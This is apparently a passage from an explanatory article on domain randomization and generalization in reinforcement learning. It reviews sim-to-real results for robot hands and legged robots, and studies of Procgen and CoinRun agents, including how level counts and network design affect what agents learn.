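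Finally, the researchers trained small separate networks to predict physical properties, such as the cube's size and mass, from the policy's internal state. At the start of a trial, the predictions were no better than chance. After a few seconds, they correctly classified the cube as larger or smaller than average more than 80 percent of the time. Accuracy for the Rubik's cube's mass was only 50 to 60 percent, where chance is 50. The researchers suggest that mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly and deliberately. They found more information about mass in the block policy, which tosses the block around.

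Accuracy for the block's size also rose with the breadth of training, from 68 percent for the policy with the narrowest ranges to 83 percent for one with much wider ranges. Training time rose too, so breadth may not be the only cause.

When a policy has memory, randomized training can favor one that identifies its environment and adjusts to it, rather than one that behaves the same way everywhere. But the policy gains no reward by estimating a property that has the same value in every episode. None of these experiments tested whether the policy could adapt to a property that had stayed constant throughout training.

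### Disturbances that training did not include

Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the real hand while it worked on the Rubik's cube. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. Training had included none of these, yet the hand managed several flips and face turns in every case. The researchers did not measure how much its performance dropped, though OpenAI notes that it was below its peak.

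This is some evidence that varied training helps with things nobody thought to vary. However, the simulator did vary parameters with similar effects. A glove mostly changes friction and the shape of the fingers, and the simulator had randomized friction and the sizes of the hand's parts. Tied fingers resemble fingers with restricted joints, and a poke resembles the random forces that acted on the cube in training. The policy may have handled these new disturbances because it had already trained on similar effects.

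The real hand was outside the training distribution, as the real photographs probably were for the object detector. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) explains that the simulator treats every object as rigid, so it cannot reproduce soft rubber fingertips or tendons that stretch. Policies transferred anyway, perhaps because the simulated block slipped and lagged roughly as a real one does.

Akkaya and colleagues acknowledged that ADR cannot randomize an effect that the simulator does not model, and they tried to compensate by adding interference that was not meant to represent any real effect. In every episode, a neural network with random weights altered the policy's commands and pushed on the cube's pieces, with ADR controlling the strength. In transfer between simulations, this worked better than an adversary trained to make the policy fail, which the researchers attributed to the greater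 variety of random networks. People still had to decide that the interference would take the form of altered commands and forces.

### Failures from effects outside the list

In the clearest failure of this kind, from 2018, the edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole on the real hand and the policy got stuck. The simulated hand had no screw holes, and changing the friction or using a heavier block would not have produced one, so the policy had no chance to learn how to free the object.

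Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried other objects. A policy trained further on an octagonal prism, using randomizations designed for the block, reached a median of 5 targets. With a sphere, they never got more than a few rotations in a row. They suggest that this was because they had not randomized any parameter related to rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to imperfections such as screw holes, but they did not test which explanation was right. For the 2019 Rubik's cube policy, people included rolling friction in the list of parameters to randomize.

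The strongest measurement comes from a correction to the simulated fingers. In the 2018 simulator, the two outer joints of each finger bent by about the same amount, whereas on the real hand the nearer joint bends first, as in a human finger. Akkaya and colleagues added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this, then recalibrated the model. On a simplified cube with only two movable faces, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face turns on the real hand, and one trained in the new simulator averaged 14.3. The new simulator combined the tendon with the recalibration, and each policy had only ten trials, so the contribution of the tendon alone is unclear. But randomizing joint stiffness or damping over a wider range would not obviously have corrected the order in which the joints bend, an error that someone had to find by comparing the real fingers with the simulated ones.

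### Robot hands in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who train robot hands in simulation still randomize physics, and some still widen the ranges as performance improves. In *ADEPT* (2026), the ranges for an object's mass and friction widen once the policy's success rate passes a threshold. The mass eventually ranges from half to three times its normal value. One of the training pipelines in *AnyViewDex* (2026) widens its physics ranges over 50 levels of difficulty while training a teacher policy that has access to extra information from the simulator. A second policy, which works from images, then learns to imitate the teacher.

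Fixed, hand-chosen ranges remain common. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies joint stiffness and damping by a factor between 0.3 and 3, while *Beyond Binary* (2026) varies a peg's mass only from 30 to 40 grams. A language model can also design the randomization, as in DrEureka, which the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes as matching human-designed settings on hand tasks.

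A parameter can also be randomized in the code without varying in training. In *Aero Hand Open* (2026), the program drew a random friction and mass for the cube in every simulation, but later steps overwrote both, so the policies trained with a friction of 0.3 and a mass of 69.2 grams throughout. The researchers noticed this and list both as not randomized. A team that missed it could easily have reported that its policies were robust to changes in friction and mass, even though neither had varied in training.

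The larger change since 2019 is that more effort goes into modeling the hand before any randomization. *Ego2Real* (2026) first fits the simulated hand to the real one, then randomizes the remaining mismatch, including delays, joint offsets and the coupling between joints, which the OpenAI simulator modeled incorrectly in 2018. It still randomizes the physical properties of the hands and the object, and adds noise and delays to what the policy observes. The survey also describes work that learns each joint's behavior from data the robot collects by itself.

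Some groups look for effects missing from their simulators by studying how the real hand fails. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026), the simulator randomly withholds new commands from some joints, which keep following their old ones. The researchers report that this helped transfer more than anything else they tried, and that it closely matches their hardware's main faults, which are motor lag, slack and missed commands. OpenAI simulated delays and slack in 2018 for similar reasons.

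Recent work has also returned to touch sensing. *DexMani* (2026) adds noise to simulated touch readings and then reduces each one to contact or no contact, so the policy never receives exact pressures, which would be hard to simulate. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) simulates touch in more detail and models how the motors turn electric current into force. It attributes the limited use of simulation training in robot hands to poor touch sensors and motor models, although such training is already standard for walking robots.

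## Walking robots with and without randomized physics

OpenAI's robot hand hardly worked without randomization, and by 2020 many researchers also randomized the physics when they trained walking robots, though a few had reported success without it. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) studied when randomized physics is needed. They used a simulator whose physics never changed to train policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. The policies worked on the real robot with no further training. In an earlier project with the same robot model and similar movements, policies had failed to transfer directly.

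### A four-legged robot trained in one simulator

The policy observes the robot's orientation, velocity and joint angles, along with a commanded speed and gait. It outputs a target angle for each of the 12 joints, and earns reward for following a rough sketch of the gait. A simple controller then sets the torque of each motor:

torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed.

The proportional gain, k_p, works like the stiffness of a spring. The higher it is, the harder the motor pulls toward the target angle, and the less easily the leg gives way when it hits something. Xie and colleagues used a low gain of 40.

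The robustness tests increased one disturbance at a time until the robot could no longer keep its balance for 10 seconds. When trotting, the simulated robot could carry an extra 9 kg on average and tolerate a delay of 17 milliseconds in its commands. The real robot managed 10 kg and 16 milliseconds. When pacing, in which both legs on one side swing together, the robot carried an extra 20 kg in simulation but only 8 kg in reality, so the simulator was not especially accurate. The policies still had room for error, because the manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically within 5 percent of the true value and the robot's own delay is usually below 4 milliseconds.

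Training still varied the commanded speed and stepping rate, and the learning algorithm added random noise to every action, as is common in reinforcement learning. This noise may have produced some of the robustness. The researchers also made adjustments on the real robot, such as updating the target angles more often and correcting drift in its velocity estimate.

### Design choices that randomization did not fix

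The earlier Laikago policies did not receive the body's velocity, and their motors used a proportional gain of 220. To test whether these choices explained the failures, Xie and colleagues trained pacing policies without the velocity reading and trotting policies with a gain of 160. They trained each kind with and without randomizing the robot's mass (by 20 percent), rotational inertia (by 50 percent), gain (by 20 either way) and delay (0 to 20 milliseconds). The table gives the largest disturbance each kind of policy could handle in simulation, averaged over three training runs, and the result on the real robot.

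| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, standard design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Succeeded |
| Pacing, no velocity reading | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Failed |
| The same, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Failed |
| Trotting, standard design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Succeeded |
| Trotting, high gain | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | Failed |
| The same, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | Failed |

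Without a velocity reading, the pacing robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell over. Training with random sideways pushes did not help. With the high gain, the trotting robot moved stiffly and stumbled when a foot touched the ground earlier or later than expected. Randomizing mass or delay does not add a velocity reading or lower the gain.

Randomization made the policies much more tolerant of delay but reduced the extra mass they could carry, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. The pacing policies had trained with gains between 20 and 60 but fell over when the gain dropped below about 30. Training maximizes average return, so a policy can do badly at some values within its training range.

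Delay was also where randomization helped the standard design. When Xie and colleagues trained a policy with only delay randomized, up to 20 milliseconds, it tolerated delays of up to 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the real robot.

These results may not hold for other robots. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) describes another four-legged robot that moved shakily when its controller had trained without randomized physics, and attributes this to small errors in the simulated leg lengths, motor positions and center of mass. Xie and colleagues expect larger problems with running and jumping.

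### Removing one parameter at a time

Randomization was essential in an earlier experiment with a robot arm. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a Fetch arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, some over very wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm, for example, varied from a quarter to four times its normal value. They did little calibration, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently given the same commands.

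A policy trained without randomization failed all 10 attempts on the real arm. A policy of the same design, also without memory, succeeded in 67 percent of 12 attempts after randomized training. With memory, the success rate rose to 89 percent. The researchers then trained further policies with memory, each time leaving one kind of variation out:

| Left out of training | Success on the real arm | Attempts |
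|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Variation in the time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Observation noise | 25% | 12 |
| Variation in the arm's mass | 64% | 22 |
| Variation in the puck's friction | 48% | 27 |

All four kinds of variation helped, although the numbers of attempts are small and the reported margins of error appear to cover only chance differences between attempts, not between training runs. Timing and sensor noise had the two largest effects. This partly agrees with the Laikago experiments, in which randomized delay also helped.

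The two studies are compatible if randomization helps mainly when the simulator is wrong about something that matters for the task. Peng and colleagues had a poorly calibrated arm and a puck whose motion depends heavily on friction. Xie and colleagues had a fairly accurate model of a robot with short delays, and their controller tolerated the remaining errors.

### Random forces instead of random parameters

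Randomizing parameters might also help simply because it disturbs the robot, regardless of which parameters vary. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) tested this by keeping a simulator's parameters fixed and applying small random forces to the robot's joints and the objects at every time step. It compared this method with ordinary parameter randomization on a Sawyer robot arm, which had to reach a point, push a puck, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target. The table shows how often policies without memory succeeded on the real arm.

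| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| Random parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% |
| Random forces and observation noise | 71% | 38% | 0% |

Random forces were also much easier to set up. They required 7 to 13 ranges, which the researchers tuned within a few hours, while parameter randomization required 31 to 67 parameters and took several days. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse, because neither method was clearly better in their more detailed results.

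The comparison allowed only a little tuning for each method, so random parameters might give better results with more. Parameter randomization also made pushing harder to learn. The policy trained with it succeeded in 55 percent of simulated attempts, compared with 100 percent for the policy trained with random forces, though each faced its own kind of variation. Some of the difference on the real arm may therefore come from poorer learning.

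Policies with memory mostly did worse than those without it, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their episodes of 6 to 8 seconds were too short for a policy to infer the physics. But Peng and colleagues trained with episodes of about 4 seconds, so episode length alone probably does not explain the difference.

Mechanics suggests why random forces can replace random parameters. Suppose a simulator gives a joint rotational inertia I, so that torque τ produces acceleration a according to Ia = τ. If the true inertia is I + ΔI, then (I + ΔI)a = τ, which is the same as

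Ia = τ − ΔI·a.

The error in inertia therefore has the same effect as an extra torque of −ΔI·a. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to a whole robot and to errors in friction, contact and the motors. Randomizing parameters amounts to adding extra torques, but only those that the simulator's equations can produce. On this account, transfer should work if the difference between simulation and reality is equivalent to one of these torques.

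### A humanoid robot on soft ground

Cha and colleagues tested what happens when the difference lies outside that set. They trained three groups of policies for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. The first group trained with randomized friction, mass, center of mass, motor properties and sensor noise, as well as random pushes. The second trained with random forces and variation in motor strength. The third trained with extra torques, which a small neural network with new random weights in each episode calculated from the robot's current state. This interference was much like OpenAI's for the Rubik's cube. All three groups also trained with random delays of up to 10 milliseconds.

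On the laboratory floor, policies from all three groups worked about equally well. The researchers then had the robot walk on a gym mat 6 cm thick. Every policy trained with random parameters fell, while some trained with random forces and all trained with random networks succeeded. In a separate simulation, the researchers added springs to the joints and commanded a speed of 0.8 m/s. Policies trained with random parameters averaged 0.00 m/s, those trained with random forces 0.06 m/s, and those trained with random networks 0.36 m/s.

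Even within the ranges used for parameter randomization, the policies trained with random networks completed 99.7 percent of simulated walks, compared with 94.1 percent for the policies trained on those ranges. Training with one kind of disturbance can therefore prepare a policy for others that never occurred in training, at least in this comparison by the developers of the new method. But soft ground and springs affect the robot partly by changing the forces at its joints, as the random networks also did, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same benefit for features unrelated to force, such as the color of a key.

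### Deciding what caused a successful transfer

If a robot walks after randomized training, the training was sufficient, but randomization was not necessarily the reason. Xie and colleagues trained the standard trotting design both with and without randomization, and both versions worked on the real robot. A team that had trained only the randomized version could easily have credited the randomization.

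To test this, researchers need a policy trained in the same way but without randomization. If that policy fails, they can remove one kind of variation at a time from the randomized training, as Peng and colleagues did, to find which kinds matter. Comparing the results with a policy trained under random forces then helps to show whether the randomized policy benefited from varying a particular parameter or just from being disturbed.

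The parameter whose randomization helped may not be the one that was wrong in the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Biped Locomotion* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that making a limb heavier changes the best policy in much the same way as raising its motor's torque limit. Varying the limb's mass could therefore prepare a policy for an error in the motor model. This helps transfer, but it makes a successful policy weak evidence about which physical errors the simulator contained.

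### The cost of wide ranges

In an invented example, a robot can walk without falling at up to 1 m/s on a slippery floor and 1.5 m/s on a rough one. Its reward equals its speed, or zero if it falls. If both floors are equally common in training and the robot cannot tell them apart, walking at 1 m/s earns 1 on average, while walking at 1.5 m/s earns only 0.75. Training therefore favors the slower speed. If the robot then works only on rough floors, its regret, the reward it misses by not walking at the best speed, is 0.5, because training on the slippery floor has made it slower for no benefit.

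The Laikago robot's top trotting speed was 1.1 m/s without randomization and 0.9 m/s with it, both in simulation and on the real robot. In Valassakis and colleagues' sliding task, the memoryless policy trained with random parameters never dropped the object on the real arm, but it never moved the object to the target. The policy trained with random forces dropped the object in 57 percent of attempts and succeeded in 14 percent.

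The review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) says randomization produces an average solution that does not suit any particular robot or environment. A policy that can identify its surroundings should avoid some of this problem, since it could walk faster after detecting a rough floor. But *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports that even a policy designed to adapt behaved cautiously after training on a wide range of conditions.

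Another solution is to base the ranges on measurements. Yu and colleagues recorded a small two-legged robot, Darwin OP2, moving its joints, standing and falling. They fitted the simulator to several random subsets of these recordings and set the training ranges to the spread of the fitted values plus a 10 percent margin. The policy also had three adjustable inputs, which they tuned in 25 trials on the real robot. This method produced controllers for walking forward, backward and sideways.

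### Measuring the motors

Yu and colleagues found that the motors were the main source of error in their simulator. More recent work has also concentrated on motors. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, hang a robot in the air, move its joints for about 20 seconds and record their angles. A search algorithm then adjusts the simulator until the simulated joints move the same way. For a robot with 12 joints, the algorithm fits 49 numbers: the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, and one delay for the whole robot.

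The data cannot determine a joint's inertia, damping and controller gains all at once, because multiplying all three by the same factor leaves the simulated motion unchanged. As in the epidemic example, different values fit the observations equally well. The researchers resolve the ambiguity by fixing the controller gains at their known values.

After this calibration, they train without randomizing the robot's own dynamics. They still vary the terrain and ground friction, push the robot at random and add noise to its observations. They trained three policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal with the same rewards and no randomized dynamics, then tested them on the robot. The policy trained with an uncalibrated model failed at forward walking, and a crane had to catch the robot. The other two, one trained with the new calibration and one with a neural network model of the motors, walked at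 about 0.85 m/s when commanded to walk at 1 m/s.

This is good evidence that an accurate motor model can make randomized dynamics unnecessary. But the comparison included no randomized policy, so we can't tell whether randomization would also have fixed the uncalibrated one. Bjelonic and colleagues also report that ANYmal used 32 percent less energy per unit of weight and distance than in earlier work, and attribute this partly to training without randomized dynamics. The earlier figure comes from an older version of the robot, though, so the hardware may explain some of the difference.

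### Current practice

Randomized physics remains standard for humanoid robots, according to *FADA* (2026), which also warns that randomizing over broad ranges often makes policies too cautious. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes training with random pushes, delays, controller gains, mass and friction. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) lists more randomized factors for a legged robot that explores mazes, including foot size, gravity and errors in the robot's estimate of its own position.

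Many groups now combine measurement and randomization. *ReLoco* (2026) uses the calibration method of Bjelonic and colleagues for a humanoid robot, then randomizes contact, inertia, motor properties and delay. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a four-legged robot trained with a neural network model of its motors and with randomized friction, bounciness and mass. Transfer was difficult until the researchers added the motor model.

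Simulator documentation gives similar advice. Genesis World's guide *Domain randomization* recommends randomizing "what you cannot measure, not what you can," because varying a well-known quantity only makes learning harder. Its example for a four-legged robot varies friction by up to 50 percent, mass by up to 25 percent and the center of mass by up to 5 cm. The *Domain Randomization Tuning Guide* for LeggedGym-Ex, software that trains legged robots, recommends calibrating the simulator first and then widening the ranges in stages, since training often fails if everything varies from the start. By default, the software randomizes friction, body mass and center of mass and pushes the robot every 15 seconds, but it does not vary delay, controller gains or joint properties.

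The LeggedGym-Ex guide lists narrow randomization ranges as the likely cause when a policy works in simulation but fails on the real robot, and it suggests widening them by 20 to 50 percent. Wider ranges would probably not have helped the Laikago policies that lacked a velocity reading.

Simulation speed also affects what people randomize. Varying joint friction, damping and inertia slows the Genesis simulator considerably, so the LeggedGym-Ex guide recommends keeping them fixed there or using another simulator. Users who keep them fixed need accurate joint measurements, because their policies are trained on only one set of values.

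## Game agents trained on more and more levels

Unlike roboticists, game researchers usually test an agent in the same kind of environment it trained in. A generator can supply as many levels as they want, so they can measure how performance changes as the training set grows.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, for this kind of test. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The game can generate levels from more than four billion seeds.

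Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, then released Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes a version of CoinRun. In every game, the agent sees an image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. The generators pick the artwork, and depending on the game they also arrange the layout, place the objects and decide when enemies appear. The descriptions of the games also mention some things that never change:

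| Game | What the generator changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Platforms, crates and obstacles | The coin is at the far right |
| Ninja | Platforms and bombs | The mushroom that earns the reward is at the end of the level |
| Climber | Platforms, enemies and stars | The last platform has a star |
| Jumper | Layout of the world and obstacles | A compass shows the direction and distance of the carrot |
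| Miner | Positions of boulders, diamonds and the exit | There are about as many boulders and diamonds in each level |
| Plunder | Types of ship, their positions and timing | A picture in the corner shows the color of the enemy ships |

Some features change from level to level but not independently. In Leaper, the player crosses a road and then a river, and the generator sets the number of lanes in each. Levels with a wide road tend to have a wide river too, so an agent rarely sees one without the other.

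Features that stay the same across levels can make a game much easier. To set the bottom of the scoring scale, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with their view of the game blanked out. In CoinRun, these agents still earned about 5 out of 10 points, meaning they reached the coin in roughly half of the levels, presumably because running and jumping to the right often works.

### Performance with more levels

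In the 2018 experiments, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. OpenAI's post about this work, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, reports that the agent with the unlimited supply played roughly 2 million levels. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels would have played each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels about 125 times.

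Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the agent that never saw the same level twice did best on new levels. In a separate game of random mazes, a considerable gap remained at 20,000 training levels.

Cobbe and colleagues ran the same test on the 16 Procgen games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of training. Agents strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. In some games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on training levels too.

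In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set passed a certain size. This is surprising, because a larger set is harder to memorize. The researchers think that agents learn skills on easy levels that help with hard ones, and that a larger set more strongly favors skills that work across levels. They also trained agents on a single difficult level in each of eight games. These agents scored zero after 200 million steps, because random play almost never reached a reward from which they could learn. Varied levels can therefore make a game learnable, apart from their effect on how agents perform on new levels.

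Factors other than the number of levels also affect the gap. In the 2018 study, agents trained on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels did better on new levels if they had a larger network, if training penalized large weights, or if randomly colored rectangles covered parts of the image. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped more than the penalty or the rectangles. All of these changes alter the agent's inductive bias without adding levels.

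*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports on a public competition in which ten finalists trained agents for the 16 Procgen games and four games that the organizers had kept secret. Each agent trained for 8 million steps, either on 200 levels per game or on an unlimited number. On a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score, the winning team scored 0.61 with 200 levels and 0.77 with unlimited levels. Every other finalist also did worse with 200 levels. Teams could submit different programs for the two tests, so the number of levels may not explain the whole difference.

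### A fixed sequence of levels

Cobbe and colleagues also tried presenting the levels in a fixed order. Each episode began on the same level, and the agent moved to the next level each time it finished one. A single failure ended the episode. This is similar to training on the old Atari games that many researchers had used, where an agent keeps encountering nearly the same situations.

Agents rarely got past the 20th level, but in most games they became good at the first several. When the levels were put in random order, the agents did so badly that Cobbe and colleagues concluded they had learned almost nothing about the game in general, even though their training scores had been rising.

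Closing the generalization gap rules out this kind of memorization, but it doesn't show how a policy would respond if features that the generator holds constant were changed. Even a million new CoinRun levels would not distinguish a policy that seeks the coin from one that goes right, because the generator always puts the coin at the right end of the level.

### What a network learns from varied levels

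In 2020, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, examined an agent that had trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and failed about 1 level in 200. Its network chose actions and also estimated the chance of reaching the coin. The researchers calculated which parts of the image raised or lowered this estimate. In the third of the network's five image-processing layers, they found features that responded to recognizable objects, such as saws, enemies and coins.

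To check one of these features, the team edited the network's weights so that the agent would no longer respond to saws. The share of levels it failed by hitting a saw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while its other failures hardly changed. When the team used the original network and made the saws invisible, the agent hit a saw in 32 percent of levels, so the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting them.

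The team's diversity hypothesis is that features people can understand tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level. A network that can succeed by memorizing does not need features that apply to new situations, and people find those features easier to understand. The team did not expect varied training to be enough in every case, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

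They tested the idea by training two networks on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers then independently judged whether the features in each network made sense. The table shows averages over the two networks, except in the last column, which shows averages over the four ratings (one from each researcher for each network). The lowest and highest values are in brackets.

| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged understandable |
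|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 20% (4–53) |
| 300 | 100% | 67% | 13% (6–23) |
| 1,000 | 100% | 74% | 14% (10–21) |
| 3,000 | 100% | 90% | 35% (24–45) |
| 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 68% (54–90) |
| 30,000 | 100% | 99% | 85% (75–90) |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99% | 84% (70–96) |

The two networks succeeded on 62 and 64 percent of new levels after training on 100 levels, and both succeeded on just over 99 percent after training on 100,000. Their training scores barely differed, so no one could have told from those scores which networks would do well on new levels.

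The ratings are much less reliable. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53 percent of the features understandable and the other judged 9 percent. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The team calls the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven." Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on new levels improved but the ratings did not.

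When the network was trained on only 100 levels, its estimate of success rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level. The team thinks the network had memorized how long each level takes. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects, which could serve as landmarks in a level the agent had played thousands of times.

### Variation in objects and variation in pixels

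Almost all the understandable features appeared in the layer that located objects. CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects but varies little at other levels of abstraction. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the network's early layers seem mostly to have memorized the color combinations that distinguish them. The rules are also few and simple, and the features in the later layers were mixtures of objects that the team found hard to interpret.

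This agrees with the diversity hypothesis, but an attempt to extend it to the early layers failed. The team had tried to learn what the features respond to by generating images that activate them as strongly as possible. This works well for networks trained on photographs, but for the CoinRun network it produced only clouds of color. The team suspected that the game's images were too uniform, so it retrained the network with randomly generated artwork for the objects and also added random noise to the images. Neither change made a noticeable difference.

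They attribute this to how little visual ability CoinRun requires. Even with varied artwork, an agent can tell objects apart by simple shortcuts, such as a small arrangement of pixels. As with the yellow key, training gives the agent no incentive to abandon a shortcut that still earns full reward.

The original network made at least one mistake that suggests such a shortcut. When a curved, yellowish-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, the network's estimate of the chance of success rose briefly from 95 to 98 percent. The team concluded that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin. The error was too brief to affect what the agent did.

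### CoinRun with unfamiliar artwork

CoinRun's generator picks from 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles. An agent that trains on enough levels will see all of this artwork, after which new levels will only rearrange it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, tested agents on artwork they had never seen.

An ordinary agent trained on a single level completed it every time in training. When only the background was changed, the agent succeeded in just 34.6 percent of attempts, even though exactly the same moves would still have worked. Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and color saturation during training raised the success rate on new backgrounds to 43.1 percent.

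Lee and colleagues' own method raised it to 78.1 percent. They passed each image through an extra network layer with random weights before the agent saw it, and drew new weights at every training update. This scrambles colors and textures while keeping objects in place. The agent saw the original image one time in ten, on average. Training also penalized differences between the network's internal responses to the original and scrambled images.

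In a larger experiment, agents trained on 500 levels with half of the artwork and were tested on 1,000 other levels with the other half. Agents trained with colored rectangles over parts of the image completed 39.8 percent of the test levels, compared with 58.7 percent for agents trained with the random layer. The test levels had new layouts and new artwork, so these figures do not show how much each contributed to the failures. Agents that train on only 500 levels struggle with new layouts even when the artwork is familiar.

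Scrambling the images an agent sees, by passing them through a random layer, can work better than adding a few more visual styles to its training. In a three-dimensional maze game, ordinary agents trained with one style of walls and floor scored 55 points in unfamiliar surroundings, and those trained with 16 styles scored 218. Agents with the random layer scored 358 after training with one style.

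Lee and colleagues also applied the method to an image classifier trained on photographs in which all the dogs were bright and all the cats were dark. The test photographs showed dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary network got 95 percent of the training photographs right but only 40.3 percent of the test ones. Guessing would have given about 50 percent, so the network had evidently relied on brightness. With the random layer, accuracy on the test photographs rose to 84.4 percent.

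Varying the misleading cue itself clearly reduced reliance on it. The researchers also chose their training settings with other photographs of dark dogs and bright cats, so they used some information from outside the training data.

Another of their experiments shows how an agent may replace one cue with another. The agent had to collect a gold coin and avoid a silver one in a CoinRun level. Scrambling the colors should have made this difficult, but the agents still did well, including with new backgrounds. Lee and colleagues explain that the agents could use other differences between the coins, such as their location, since the layout never changed. They did not move the coins to test this.

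### Information about individual levels

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a network's internal activity reveals about the particular level the agent is playing. They studied algorithms that train an actor, which is the policy, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor and critic often share most of one network, but earlier researchers had found that agents did better in Procgen when each had its own.

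Garcin and colleagues measured how much a network's internal activity helps to predict which training level the agent is playing, a quantity called mutual information. If it is zero, nobody could tell the level from the activity. When the actor and critic had separate networks instead of a shared one, the mutual information fell by 20 percent in the actor and rose by 35 percent in the critic.

They illustrate the reason with an invented assembly line, where an agent accepts or rejects parts one at a time. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, but the future reward also depends on how many parts are left, which varies by level. A critic therefore benefits from recognizing the level, but an actor that recognizes it may learn rules that work only on that level, such as rejecting the triangle whenever there are three parts on the line. This account fits the CoinRun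 network that seemed to have memorized how long its 100 levels take, because its actor and critic shared most of their layers.

The study also derives an upper limit on the generalization gap, proportional to the square root of I/n, where I is the actor's information about level identity and n is the number of training levels. The limit falls as the number of levels grows or as the actor responds less to the peculiarities of each level.

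A feature that is the same in every level carries no information about which level the actor is in. An actor could rely entirely on such a feature and still have zero mutual information with level identity, and therefore no generalization gap. Going right in CoinRun is one example. Methods that make a network ignore the differences between levels reduce memorization, but they don't stop it from relying on what the levels have in common.

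Some of the algorithms periodically train the actor's network to predict future reward as well as choose actions. Garcin and colleagues found that this improved performance only when each update used a large and varied batch of experience. They suggest that varied batches help the actor learn the parts of the prediction that hold across levels.

### Level counts and random play in 2026

Recent work confirms that more levels usually help, though not always. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained agents on 100 to 50,000 generated levels of Super Mario Bros. and tested them on 1,000 new ones. All the agents earned rewards for progress and finishing. "Killers" also earned rewards for defeating enemies, and "collectors" for picking up coins and other items. The table shows the percentage of new levels that each kind of agent finished at least once in ten attempts.

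| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

Going from 10,000 to 50,000 levels helped the collectors, made little difference to the runners and hurt the killers. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so those with more levels had less practice on each. The researchers suggest that fighting enemies is risky and may take more practice to learn. They also note that they did not measure how different the levels were. One generator produced all of them, and 50,000 levels may not have been much more varied than 10,000. Similarly, Tobin and colleagues had found that their object detector gained little from thousands of extra scenes that used the same textures.

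The generalization gap can also be misleading when agents are weak. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents on 200 levels in each of eight Procgen games with a small computing budget, then compared them with an agent that pressed buttons at random. In CoinRun the gap was almost exactly zero, but the agents did poorly on both training and new levels, reaching the coin in only 57 percent of new levels, compared with 33 percent for random play.

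In Heist, the player must unlock doors with keys to reach a gem. Agents trained for longer with a different setup on 200 levels finished 69 percent of those levels, but only 30 percent of new ones, about the same as random play.

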